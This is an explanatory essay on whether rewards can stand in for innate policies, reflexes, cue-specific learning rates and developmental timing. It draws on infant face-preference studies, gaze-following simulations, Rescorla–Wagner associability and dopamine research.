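The correction applied when the learner chooses an action depends only on the advice in force at the start of learning. If the second set of estimates starts at zero, the learner can skip this correction, but it then has no preference on first exposure. The extra reward therefore cannot supply an inborn preference for an action. An animal using this method would also need a second learning system solely to compute its rewards.

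### An innate policy that never lets go

The head start in these examples fades as the infant learns the value of faces and toys. Some innate responses might instead have a constant influence. We can represent such a response as an innate policy π₀, which gives each action a probability in each state. The learner then maximises its reward minus a penalty for departing from π₀. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)] over the actions that the learner's policy π selects. A number β sets the weight of the penalty.

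At each step, then, the learner counts its reward as r − β log [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]. Splitting the logarithm gives

r + β log π₀(a|s) − β log π(a|s)

The middle term depends only on the state and the action, so it can serve as an ordinary reward. The last term, averaged over the learner's choices, is β times the entropy of its policy, which measures how unpredictable those choices are. The two expressions are equal for every action at every step, so they give every policy the same discounted total, and the same policy maximises both. A learner with no innate policy but with an entropy bonus of size β therefore has the same optimum if its reward is R′ = R + β log π₀.

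If the baseline learner does not already have an entropy bonus, R′ has to include one. R′ then becomes a learner-dependent reward, because the bonus depends on the learner's current policy.

For a single choice, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a) e^(r(a)/β). Suppose the innate policy looks at the face 90% of the time and at the toy 10% of the time, and β is 0.5. If the two are equally rewarding, the infant still looks at the face 90% of the time. If the toy is worth 1 more than the face, this falls to 55%. The innate preference is equivalent to rewards of −0.05 for looking at the face and −1.15 for looking at the toy.

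These rewards produce the right optimal policy but don't reproduce the initial behavior. An infant with the innate policy looks at the face 90% of the time from the start. The baseline infant starts at 50% and changes only after experiencing the penalties.

If the innate policy never takes an action, the matching penalty would have to be infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and a single experience of that penalty would ruin the learner's estimate. A finite penalty can come close. With β at 0.5, a penalty of about 6.9 makes an action a million times less likely than an equally good one with no penalty. But a large enough reward for the action would overcome any finite penalty, though not an innate probability of zero.

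### Faces in the first hour of life

Moving the eyes is an action, so all of this applies to what infants look at. An infant might look at faces because looking at them is rewarding, because it starts with a high estimate of that action, or because a reflex turns its eyes. (Attention can also change how much an infant learns about things already in view, which is closer to a change in learning rate.)

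Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) came close to testing first exposure in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*. They moved a drawing of a face, two scrambled versions of it and a blank in front of 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes, none of whom had seen a real face. The newborns followed the unscrambled face with their eyes and heads significantly more than the other stimuli.

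Morton and Johnson write in *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (1991) that developmental psychologists largely ignored this result. Morton, Johnson and colleagues repeated the experiment on 24 newborns about 37 minutes old. An experimenter who did not know which picture she was holding moved it in an arc at about 5° a second. The newborns' eyes followed the face for 48° on average, the scrambled face for 40° and the blank for 21°. The gap between the face and the scrambled face is much smaller than the gap between either and the blank, so most of the tracking was a response to the presence of any pattern.

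The limit on first exposure doesn't rule out reward as the explanation, because a newborn could have learned during the test. Following a picture for 48° takes nearly ten seconds, and the experimenter made up to seven attempts on each side and scored the largest turn. If the sight of a face is pleasant from birth, a newborn that learned very quickly could have discovered that following the picture prolonged the pleasure. Only the direction of the very first movement can't be explained by reward, and the score doesn't separate it from later movements.

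Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, tested newly hatched chicks alongside human newborns because most of the newborns in earlier studies already had several hours of visual experience. The review *Face detection mechanisms* reports that chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face prefer face-like patterns. They are therefore unlikely to have learned this preference from earlier faces, though what is innate may be less specific than a picture of a face. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes newborns who looked longer at triangles and trapezoids with more features at the wide end, which suggests that a general preference for certain arrangements could explain the preference for faces.

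Changes after birth are harder to explain with a constant reward for looking at faces. In *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues found that infants lose their tendency to follow faces further than other patterns during their second month. Morton and Johnson describe a separate experiment that measured how long infants looked at still pictures. Five-week-olds showed no preference, ten-week-olds looked longest at the face, and 12 of 15 nineteen-week-olds looked at it less than at each of the three alternatives. The studies reviewed in *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* mostly agree that there is a gap in the preference between one and three months, but they find a consistent preference for faces after three and a half months. The nineteen-week-olds may have looked less at the face because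 it was a schematic drawing, too plain to hold their interest.

Morton and Johnson explain the early decline with two mechanisms, CONSPEC and CONLERN. CONSPEC contains some information about the structure of faces and directs a newborn's looking. CONLERN learns what faces look like from the examples CONSPEC brings into view, and does not affect looking until about two months of age. In a footnote, they caution that by "preference" they do not mean "motivated interest", so their theory allows for a reflex that involves no reward.

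A head start that fades with experience would also explain why a preference disappears. But in *Orienting Toward Face‐Like Stimuli in Early Childhood*, Shah, Happé and colleagues (2015) found that 25 children aged five and six responded faster to a target when a face-like pattern, rather than a control pattern, had appeared at its location. They also cite similar reflexive responses in adults. A head start should not survive years of looking at faces, unless faces turned out to be about as rewarding as the child initially estimated. Both findings are easier to explain if the response is a reflex that other influences on looking come to mask in some tests.

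More recent measurements confirm an early preference but don't separate its causes. Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth*, showed 130 newborns a 70-second video with a smiling face on one side and swinging pendulum balls on the other. The newborns looked at the face for 32.0 seconds on average and at the balls for 24.75. Girls spent 58.5% of their looking time on the face and boys 51.2%. The newborns were 33 hours old on average, so they already had time to associate faces with milk and warmth, and the face and the balls also differed in colour, contrast and kind of motion.

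If a single innate reward for faces governed all of an infant's responses to them, infants who scored high on one test of social attention should tend to score high on others. *Lack of concordance among infant social attention measures* reports that such measures do not agree. One measure was the share of time infants spent looking at a face among three objects, and some infants contributed as few as two eight-second trials. Noise may therefore explain part of the disagreement, but the result still does not support a single underlying reward.

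### What a reward for looking can teach

The case for reward is stronger for behaviors that infants learn later. By the end of their first year, most infants look where an adult is looking. In *Gaze following*, Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues (2006) built a simulated infant that learns to do this only from rewards for looking at things.

The infant faces a caregiver, with ten places around them where an interesting target may appear. Every quarter of a second, the infant decides whether and where to move its eyes. Looking at the caregiver or the target gives a reward of 1, and looking at an empty place gives 0. The reward shrinks as the infant keeps looking at the same thing and recovers when it looks elsewhere. When the target moves, the caregiver looks at the target's new place 75% of the time. The infant can tell which way the caregiver's head is pointing only while looking at the caregiver.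 It has no reflexes and learns by Sarsa with a softmax choice rule.

The agent first learned to alternate its gaze between the caregiver and other places, and then slowly learned to look where the caregiver was looking. Over the whole learning period, it spent 49% of its time looking at the caregiver and 14% looking at the target. When looking at the target gave no reward, it did not learn to follow the caregiver's gaze.

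Triesch and colleagues then changed the reward for looking at the caregiver to imitate two developmental conditions. With a reward of −1, meant to resemble the aversion to faces seen in some autistic people, the infant spent 1% of its time looking at the caregiver and almost never followed her gaze. But when it did look at her, it became increasingly likely to look next where she was looking, so it was learning a skill it had little reason to use. Triesch and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some autistic children follow a person's gaze when asked but seldom do so unprompted.

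They also tried a very high reward for faces, to imitate Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which children are unusually drawn to faces. The caregiver was now worth 5 and the target 0.5. Time on the caregiver barely rose, to 51%, but time on the target fell to 5%. The caregiver was so rewarding that where the infant looked between glances at the caregiver made little difference.

So a reward can replace an inborn tendency to look at faces well enough to produce a complex skill. The simulation does not show that the reward is needed, because the infant only needs to see the caregiver's head often enough, and a reflex that turned its eyes to her every few seconds would also provide that. Researchers could test this by setting the caregiver's reward to 0 and adding such a reflex. Later work has kept to rewards. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* (Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura, 2020) uses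 Q-learning to simulate how an adult's communicative signals and the infant's internal state affect the learning.

### A teaching signal that is not a reward

Innate mechanisms can also help an infant find the right things to learn from without rewarding it or moving its eyes. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a program that learned to recognise hands and gaze direction from 30 videos lasting about 65 minutes, without human labels.

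Hands are hard to learn about because they are small, change shape constantly and don't stand out. The program looked for what Ullman and colleagues call mover events, in which something moves into contact with a stationary part of the scene and changes it. It divided each frame into small squares and recorded a mover event when a square was stable for two seconds, motion entered and left it within a second, and it then became stable again with a different appearance. A hand picking up a cup produces this sequence, but a person walking past does not. Detecting the sequence requires no knowledge of hands or even of objects.

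The program took 2,500 image patches around these events as presumed examples of hands. Ullman and colleagues compared them with the patches that other methods would have chosen:

| How the program chose its 2,500 patches | Share that contained a hand |
|---|---|
| Mover events | 64.7% |
| Any strong motion | 16.8% |
| Features typical of images of people | 1.8% |
| Visual salience | 0.5% |
| General likelihood of containing an object | 0.2% |

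The first detector found only 2% of the hands in new videos, but 97% of its detections were correct. It then gathered more examples by following the detected hands for up to two seconds and by learning where hands lie in relation to the face and arms. After three rounds, it performed almost as well as a detector trained on human labels.

The program also learned about gaze from mover events, since people usually look at what they are about to pick up. At each event, it stored an image of the person's face and the direction from the face to the event. It then estimated the gaze of people it had never seen, and on 807 test images it approached the accuracy of two human observers. The videos were easy in some respects, since the actors moved objects around on a table and Ullman and colleagues dropped images in which the program found no face or both observers were wrong by more than 30°. They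 leave open whether infants are born with a sensitivity to mover events or learn it early.

A reward for looking at mover events would draw an infant's eyes to hands, and so provide similar images to learn from, but it would teach the direction of gaze differently. In Ullman and colleagues' program, a mover event provides the correct direction for that face, whereas a reward provides only a score for the direction the learner tried. In the simulation by Triesch and colleagues, most early tries miss because there are ten places to choose from. Their simulated infant can end up looking in the right direction, as the program does, but it gets there by different updates and probably needs far more experience. We can't measure the difference from these two studies, because the simulated infant could read the direction of the head from the start, while the program had to work it out from images.

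### Reward or reflex

A potential-based reward would not keep a baseline infant looking at faces as much as an infant with an orienting reflex does. Once the baseline infant has learned, it looks at faces only as much as it would with its other rewards alone.

Any other looking reward can last, but it changes which behaviour is best in at least some environments. In Triesch and colleagues' simulation, if the reward for looking at the caregiver did not wear off, the best policy would be to stare at her forever. An infant with a lasting reward for looking at faces will give up other things to do so, and will learn to do whatever brings faces into view.

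A reflex turns an infant's eyes toward faces without giving faces any value to the infant. It can last for life, and it gives the infant no reason to seek faces out. Every reflexive look still takes time from something else, and the infant cannot suppress the reflex when there is something better to do.

The innate policy with a constant pull falls between these cases. The infant that looked at the face 90% of the time dropped to 55% when the toy became more valuable, so it trades looking against other rewards. But the infant won't make any effort to bring up a face. When all the sights on offer are equally rewarding, it loses nothing by following the innate policy, so a display with a face is worth exactly as much to it as one without. Giving up looks at faces for a better reward is therefore weak evidence that the looks were rewarding, and making an effort to see a face is much better evidence.

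An experimenter could test for this by showing newborns a face only when they suck harder on a dummy, and showing other newborns a scrambled face for the same effort. The pictures would appear straight ahead, so that the newborns wouldn't need to turn their eyes. Triesch and colleagues cite evidence that learning from reward may be present at birth, so the test might work at that age. It would have to take place very early, before feeding gives faces a learned value, or use chicks with no experience of faces. Existing work on chicks doesn't settle the matter, because walking towards a sight can be a reflex, just as turning the eyes can. *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain*, for example, describes newly hatched chicks that moved towards a screen showing two hens approaching each other and spent more time near it than near one showing hens moving back to back.

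A second test would deliver milk only when the infant looks away from a face. Corkum and Moore tried something similar in 1998, rewarding eight-month-olds with an interesting display for looking in a particular direction after an adult turned her head. The infants learned to look the same way as the adult, but had more trouble learning to look the opposite way. Triesch and colleagues object that some of the infants may already have known how to follow a gaze. They also object that the motion of a turning head draws an infant's eyes along with it, but that response is itself much like a reflex.

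A reflex would be the natural explanation if newborns kept turning to faces even when they got less milk for doing so, and did not suck harder to see a face. But if they sucked harder to see a face than to see a scrambled face, faces would have to be rewarding to them, whether or not a reflex was also turning their eyes.

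## Associability and the credit given to each cue

An animal can learn more about one cue than another even when it can easily perceive both. Suppose a monkey eats ripe fruit that is red and smells sweet. Whether it later relies on the colour or the smell depends partly on their associability, or how fast it learns about each. Genes may influence this, as the selectively bred fruit flies suggest. A suitable reward can make up for any difference in rate if there is only one cue to learn about, but no reward can do so if two cues always occur together.

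### How several cues share one error

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how animals learn which cues predict an outcome. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call it by far the most influential of the models from the 1970s and 1980s that relied on prediction errors. The rule gives the change in each cue's associative strength, V, on one trial:

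ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

A cue's associative strength, V, is how strongly it leads the animal to expect the outcome. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, so λ − ΣV is the prediction error. The change in V is this error multiplied by the cue's salience, α, and a rate that depends on the outcome, β. In the examples below, β is constant, so a single rate for each cue replaces αβ, and the reward is used as λ.

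The associative strength of every cue present changes in response to the same error. This explains blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats. If one cue already predicts an outcome fully, an animal learns almost nothing about a second cue presented with it, because ΣV already equals λ. The rule also explains overshadowing, in which the more salient of two cues comes to produce more of the response.

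The rule does not explain latent inhibition, in which an animal that has often met a cue with no consequences is slower to learn about it later. Under the rule, those early meetings should have no effect, because the animal expects nothing and gets nothing, so the error is zero.

Two later theories let α change with experience. *A Theory of Attention* (Mackintosh, 1975) proposed that α rises for a cue that predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and falls for one that predicts it worse. *A Model for Pavlovian Learning* (Pearce and Hall, 1980) proposed that α rises with the size of recent prediction errors, so animals learn fastest about cues whose consequences have recently surprised them. Both theories can explain latent inhibition, but they disagree about a cue that has long been reliable. If red has always meant ripe fruit, its α is high in Mackintosh's theory and low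 in Pearce and Hall's.

Some evidence supports learning rates that adjust as Pearce and Hall proposed. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* compares models with a fixed rate, a rate that declines over trials, and a rate that depends on past prediction errors. A model of the third kind, with an added response to novelty, accounted for how the neurons' responses changed during learning.

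### One cue and a reward that fades

Suppose colour is the only cue, and a red fruit is worth 1. The original monkey learns about colour at a rate of 0.3, and the baseline monkey at 0.1. On each trial, the original monkey's V rises by 0.3(1 − V) and the baseline monkey's by 0.1(r − V), where r is the reward it receives. The two changes are equal if

r = V + 3(1 − V)

The first few fruits then have these effects:

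| Fruit | V before | Reward the baseline monkey needs | V after, both monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.98 | 0.657 |
| 4 | 0.657 | 1.686 | 0.760 |

The reward falls towards 1 as V rises towards 1. It depends on V, so it is learner-dependent, like the changing punishments in the snake example. But if every red fruit is good to eat, V depends only on how many the monkey has eaten, so after n fruits the next reward should be 1 + 2 × 0.7ⁿ. Genes could fix that schedule in advance by making a new food extra pleasant for the first few meals. The baseline monkey would then match the original at every update.

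The schedule stops working if some red fruits turn out to be empty. For an empty fruit, the original monkey gets a reward of 0, but the baseline monkey needs a reward of −2V, which is −1.02 when V is 0.51. Since V now depends on which fruits were empty, the circuit that delivers the reward has to keep its own running estimate of V, updated at a rate of 0.3, so the baseline monkey needs a copy of the fast learner inside its reward system.

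With the same rewards, the two monkeys would differ even after a lifetime of practice. If half of all red fruits are empty, both estimates hover around 0.5, but the last few fruits influence the fast learner more. Its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.11 for the slow learner, so the two may often make different choices. Fixed rewards of 1.42 for a full fruit and −0.42 for an empty one would give the slow learner's estimate the same average and spread as the fast learner's, but it would still rise and fall more slowly.

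Something like this substitution may happen in people. *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* reports that people scale prediction errors relative to the variability of rewards, which gives them a higher learning rate when rewards vary less. Halving an error has the same effect on an estimate as halving the learning rate, so a researcher could not tell from choices alone which of the two the brain had changed.

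### Two cues that always occur together

Now suppose every fruit has both its colour and its smell. The original monkey learns about colour at a rate of 0.3 and smell at 0.1. The baseline monkey learns about each at 0.2. Both monkeys receive a reward of 1 for each fruit.

| After fruit | Original: colour | Original: smell | Baseline: colour | Baseline: smell | Total, both monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
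| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.588 | 0.196 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.784 |
| Many | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The monkeys expect the same from every fruit they meet, and nobody could tell them apart by watching them eat. Their expectations differ when one cue occurs alone. If they smell a fruit in the dark, the baseline monkey expects 0.5 and the original monkey expects 0.25.

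No reward can give the baseline monkey strengths of 0.75 and 0.25. Its strengths for colour and smell both start at zero, and on every trial both change by the same rate times the same error, so they stay equal. This is true even if the reward is large, negative, dependent on age or calculated from the monkey's own estimates, because changing the reward only changes the size or sign of the update that both strengths share.

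With a single Q-value, we could solve the update equation for the reward that gives the desired change. Here two numbers have to change by different amounts, and we can still choose only one reward.

The same limit applies to an attention bias that makes one cue register more strongly than another. If colour registers with intensity a, its contribution to the prediction is a times its weight. Each error changes that weight in proportion to a, so the contribution changes in proportion to a². A bias that makes colour register 1.73 times as strongly therefore triples its associability. Reward can train eye movements, because they are actions. It could also train attention to things already in view if the animal could choose how strongly to attend to each, but the baseline monkey cannot.

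*Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (John Garcia and Robert Koelling, 1966) showed how strong such biases can be. Rats drank flavoured water, and each lick set off a flash and a click. Rats that then became ill later avoided the flavour, but not plain water with the flash and click. Rats that received electric shocks avoided the flash and click, but not the flavour.

Every rat had experienced the flavour, flash and click together, so a learner with one learning rate and one reward number would have become equally wary of all three. If each cue had its own rate, the cue with the highest rate would get most of the credit for both illness and shock. The rats' behaviour requires a rate for each pairing of cue and outcome, or something with the same effect, such as separate predictions of illness and pain, each with its own rates for the cues. The experiment alone doesn't show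 that the bias was innate, since adult rats may already have learned which kinds of cue tend to come before illness.

### The limit for any number of cues

The same reasoning extends to any learner that predicts with a weighted sum. Let x be the list of features of a situation, w the list of weights, and w·x the prediction, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Each error changes w by a multiple of x. After the learner has met the situations x₁ to x_T, its weights are therefore

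w = w₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_Tx_T

where w₀ is the starting list. The rewards affect the numbers c₁ to c_T, but they cannot change the lists that those numbers multiply. So reward can only move the weights within the span of the learner's experience, which consists of every list we can make by scaling and adding the situations it has met. This is also true of methods that pass an error back to earlier states, since they add multiples of earlier situations.

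A learner with a different rate for each feature changes its weights in other directions, because it first multiplies each feature of x by that feature's rate. Call its final weights w*, and suppose both learners started at zero. w* has a part inside the span and a part at right angles to it. A baseline learner can reach the part inside the span if its reward may depend on the situation and on its current estimates, because each c can then take any value. The other part adds zero to the prediction for every situation in the learner's experience, so the baseline learner can make the same predictions as w* in all of those situations.

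The monkeys' split is (0.75, 0.25) = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.25, −0.25), with colour first and smell second. The last pair adds nothing to the prediction for a fruit with both cues, but it adds 0.25 for a red fruit with no smell. So the baseline monkey can match the original's final behaviour in the training environment, but not its behaviour in new situations.

Even in familiar situations, the predictions may match only at the end of learning. Suppose the monkeys sometimes find a red fruit with no smell. For each unit of error on a fruit with both cues, the original monkey's prediction changes by 0.4 for that kind of fruit and by 0.3 for the odourless kind. The baseline monkey's predictions for the two kinds always change in a ratio of two to one, so no reward can give the right change for both.

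Inborn starting weights can supply what reward cannot. If a monkey with equal rates starts at (0.25, −0.25) for colour and smell, a reward of 1 takes it to (0.75, 0.25), the same weights the original monkey reaches. But if the fruit makes both monkeys ill, with a reward of −1, the original ends at (−0.75, −0.25) and mostly blames the colour, while the monkey with the starting weights ends at (−0.25, −0.75) and mostly blames the smell. The same starting weights therefore cannot replace unequal rates for both good and bad outcomes.

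In machine learning, multiplying an update by a fixed set of rates is a simple form of preconditioning. It matters because a model with more weights than data can usually fit the data in many ways. Starting from zero, a linear model with equal rates ends at the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. With unequal rates, it ends at the fit with the smallest sum after each squared weight is divided by its rate. For rates of 0.3 and 0.1, that sum is 2.5 for the original monkey's strengths and about 3.3 for an even split.

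*When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2021) found that no single preconditioner always gives the best predictions on new data, because the best one depends on how noisy the training data are and which features matter. Similarly, when two cues usually appear together, inborn learning rates help an animal if they favour the cue that will still predict the outcome once the cues appear separately.

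### When the cues come apart

A learner with equal rates can end up with unequal strengths if it sometimes meets one cue alone. In blocking, for example, the baseline monkey first learns about red fruit with no smell until colour reaches a strength of 1, and a smell that later accompanies the colour gains no strength. The monkey's experience now spans two directions instead of one.

A reward that depends on which cues are present can adjust each cue's strength during these separate encounters. Suppose the baseline monkey has reached a strength of 0.5 for each cue and now learns at a rate of 0.1. A reward of 3 for an odourless red fruit raises colour to 0.75, and a reward of −2 for the smell alone lowers smell to 0.25, so from then on the monkey has the same strengths as the original.

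But each correction comes after the monkey has met a cue alone and responded to it with the wrong strength. If the cues are the sight of a snake and the rustle of grass, the first snake the monkey sees without hearing a rustle might kill it. The reward circuit must also recognise each cue and access the monkey's current estimates, so replacing two learning rates this way takes a lot of innate machinery.

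Often, no correction is needed. If the monkey repeatedly meets each cue alone, with its real consequences, both kinds of learner reach the same average strengths under the original reward. Inborn learning rates then affect how fast and steadily each learns. These rates determine what an animal ends up expecting only when its experience doesn't show which cue matters.

Using several teaching signals also avoids the limit. If colour and smell had separate reward signals, the baseline monkey (again with a rate of 0.1 for each) could match the original at every update. When the total strength is S, the colour signal would have to be 3 − 2S and the smell signal would stay at 1. One signal for vision and another for smell would be enough here, but they couldn't separate a fruit's colour from its shape.

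The brain seems to have more than one teaching signal. Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons leading to different regions differ in their genes and activity. Even in the monkey recordings that made the reward-prediction-error theory famous, only 55 to 80% of the neurons fit the theory. Several groups now propose that different dopamine neurons serve several value estimates in parallel.

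Some of these signals may not be about reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine release in two brain regions tracked prediction errors as rats learned which neutral cue followed another, before either cue had any connection with reward. Release in both regions later tracked errors in predicting reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes a dopamine signal for errors in predicting the animal's own actions.

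These results do not show that associability reduces to reward. The animal does not learn to increase its errors about a neutral cue or an action, so those errors are not rewards in the sense used here. The experiments also do not show a separate signal for each of two cues that occur together. Such a signal would work as a learning rate for each cue, even if we called it a reward.

### Why attention might evolve

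Genes might provide more than fixed rates. Kruschke and Hullinger (2010), in *Evolution of attention in learning*, simulated the evolution of creatures that could learn what to attend to. They used highlighting, a peculiarity of human learning, as a sign of learned attention.

In a highlighting experiment, people first learn that a shared cue and an early cue together lead to one outcome. Later they learn that the shared cue and a late cue together lead to another. By the end they have seen each combination equally often. When they see the shared cue alone, they choose the early outcome about 70% of the time. When they see the early and late cues together, which they have never seen paired, they choose the late outcome about 65% of the time.

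A learner with equal learning rates for all cues and starting strengths of zero could not show this pattern under any reward. Suppose positive strengths favour the early outcome and negative strengths the late one. Each trial pairs the shared cue with either the early or the late cue and changes both strengths by the same amount, so the shared cue's strength always equals the sum of the other two. That sum is also the learner's prediction when the early and late cues appear together, so testing the shared cue alone and testing the other two together must favour the same outcome.

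Changing one cue's learning rate is enough to produce highlighting. If the late cue has twice the rate of the others, and training continues until the learner predicts 1 for the early combination and −1 for the late one, the strengths settle at 0.2 for the shared cue, 0.8 for the early cue and −1.2 for the late cue. The shared cue alone then favours the early outcome by 0.2, and the early and late cues together favour the late outcome by 0.4.

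People show highlighting with many materials, so an inborn preference for particular cues is unlikely to explain it. Kruschke and Hullinger attribute it to a shift of attention during learning. When the late trials begin, the shared cue already predicts the wrong outcome, so people turn their attention to the late cue and learn about it quickly. Data on where people look during such tasks support this account.

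In the simulation, creatures fixed to the sea floor judged whether passing objects were edible. Two of the six cues marked the context, as the tide might, and the context determined which of the other four were informative. The context changed every four trials, and each creature lived for 80. A creature's fitness was its accuracy over its whole life, which favoured fast learners. Genes determined each creature's connections, starting weights and learning rates. They could also give it adjustable connections through which one cue could strengthen or weaken the creature's response to another.

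Kruschke and Hullinger ran 50 populations of 100 creatures for 4,000 generations. Three populations never evolved the adjustable connections between cues and got at most seven of the eight kinds of object right. The other 47 learned all eight. In 43 of these, the creatures learned at similar rates in both layers of their network and showed highlighting, with preferences of about 60 to 40 in both tests. In the other four, nearly all learning took place in the output layer, and the creatures did not show highlighting. The highlighting test had no effect on fitness, so highlighting was a side effect of learning fast. The creatures that showed highlighting were also fitter. In one population, average fitness rose by 5.5 times its usual variation between generations when attention evolved.

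How much attention helped depended on the environment. When the context changed only once in a lifetime, attention helped little, because the creatures could quickly relearn everything after the change. When no cue marked a context and the trials came in random order, the best learning rates for attention were close to zero. But attention helped in one task that the output layer could have learned alone, reducing the average error from 0.211 to 0.174. Learning rates did not affect energy use in any of these simulations, so attention evolved because it made learning faster, not because it saved effort.

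The simulation did not compare attention with reward, because evolution could change how the creatures learned but not their feedback, which was always the correct answer. The argument above settles that comparison for highlighting in learners with equal learning rates and no adjustable attention. Comparing the effects of attention and reward on fitness would require a simulation in which the feedback could also evolve.

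### Dopamine as a learning rate

The distinction between reward and learning rate also matters for interpreting dopamine. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) argue that brief bursts of dopamine, which most researchers interpret as prediction errors, instead set how much an animal learns from each trial. They played thirsty mice a half-second tone and delivered sweetened water one second after it ended. The water came whatever the mice did, but with practice the mice licked in advance and collected it sooner.

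In nine mice, larger dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials were correlated with slower collection of the water 600 trials later (r = 0.81). This would be unexpected if the dopamine response were an error that drives learning, because larger errors should produce more learning. In Coddington and colleagues' model, a separate error, based on how quickly the mouse collects the water, determines the direction of learning, and dopamine determines the size of each learning step.

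To test this, they stimulated dopamine neurons as the water arrived, strongly enough to roughly double the natural response. Five mice received the stimulation only on trials when they had licked in advance, and six only when they had not. In the first group, the extra dopamine should have encouraged advance licking if it acted as a reward, and discouraged it if it raised the learning rate. A mouse that licks in advance is already close to its best performance, so chance variations mostly make it slower than expected, and learning more from those trials should weaken the habit. A mouse that has not licked is more likely to do better than expected.

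Coddington and colleagues report that the results fitted a learning rate, with less anticipatory licking in the mice they stimulated after licking than in the others. The averages printed in the article are in the opposite order, 1.0 for the mice stimulated after licking and 0.6 for the others, possibly because of a misprint. The dopamine responses to the tone agree with the stated result, at 0.3 standard deviations above baseline in the mice stimulated after licking and 2.6 in the others.

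Stronger stimulation had the opposite effect. In four more mice, long, powerful bursts after advance licking increased the licking, as a reward would. In another experiment, a flash of light was followed by stimulation but no water. After five sessions, mice that received bursts about five times the natural size had developed a dopamine response to the flash, while those that received bursts of roughly natural size had not. Many earlier experiments used strong stimulation, so they may have created a reward signal that natural bursts do not provide. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* makes a similar point about movement, which dopamine affects much more when its release exceeds natural levels. The groups of mice were small, though, and all of them learned versions of the same simple task.

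A fixed extra reward could not have produced the effect of the weaker stimulation, because it pushes learning in the same direction on every trial. A higher learning rate enlarges the existing error, so the matching reward would have to be positive when the mouse did better than expected and negative when it did worse. The reward would therefore again depend on the learner. In a simple learner, though, one number per trial would be enough, because this kind of rate multiplies the whole update without changing how it is divided among the cues.

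More recent work has not settled whether natural dopamine bursts are learning rates or prediction errors. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that stimulation in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main targets of dopamine neurons, produced dopamine activity with the pattern of a prediction error. This favours the standard theory, but not decisively, because Coddington and colleagues' model also produces responses that look like prediction errors.

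In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) keep the prediction-error account of dopamine but argue that dopamine also affects licking directly. In several sets of recordings they reanalysed, mice licked more on trials when the cue produced a larger dopamine response. They also cite an experiment in which suppressing dopamine during the cue, on a random half of trials, reduced licking on those trials. Coddington and colleagues had found no such immediate effect when they stimulated dopamine neurons during the tone; mice licked 2.3 times per second with or without stimulation. A direct effect would make licking a less reliable measure of learning, but it would not easily explain Coddington and colleagues' main result, because the stimulation that produced that result came after the advance licking on each trial.

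The rate of learning may also depend on the time between rewards. In experiments on mice, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* found that the two were proportional. Mice would then learn ten times as much from ten rewards an hour apart as from ten rewards six minutes apart. A reward could imitate this for a single cue, but it would have to be calculated from the time between rewards as well as the animal's estimates.

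Dudhabhate and Costa also cite evidence that dopamine can control the associability of stimuli. If dopamine can raise the learning rate for one cue without changing it for another cue present at the same time, no single reward number could reproduce that effect.

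## Developmental timing as reward schedule and as plasticity window

A newly hatched chick readily adopts a parent, and an older one does not. The younger chick might find company more pleasant, learn faster, or have learned nothing yet that interferes. People call all three developmental timing. If company is more pleasant early in life, the chick's reward already explains the difference. It is less obvious whether a reward could replace a change in learning rate or in the order of experience.

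### Rewards that change with age

Suppose milk gives a monkey a reward of 1 before weaning and 0 afterwards. This is an ordinary reward function once the state includes age. A baseline monkey given the same rewards can match the original at every update.

The monkey's estimates may not depend on its age, even if its rewards do. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a single estimate for suckling, that estimate will still be 0.35 after ten unrewarded attempts. A separate estimate for each age would avoid this lag but be nearly useless, because the monkey is each age only once and could never apply what it learned.

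Some age-dependent rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, let the potential of each state vary over time. If a learner arrives in s at time t and in s′ at time t′, its extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The terms cancel as they do for a fixed potential, and the usual conditions about how episodes end still apply.

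The cancellation requires a state to count for the same amount when the learner leaves as when it arrived, even if the potential has changed in between. An animal's reward system would therefore have to store the potential on arrival. Artificial learners that replay stored experiences have a similar problem. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that updating only the arrival term of a stored experience breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both terms with the current potential is safer because it gives an ordinary fixed-potential reward until the potential changes.

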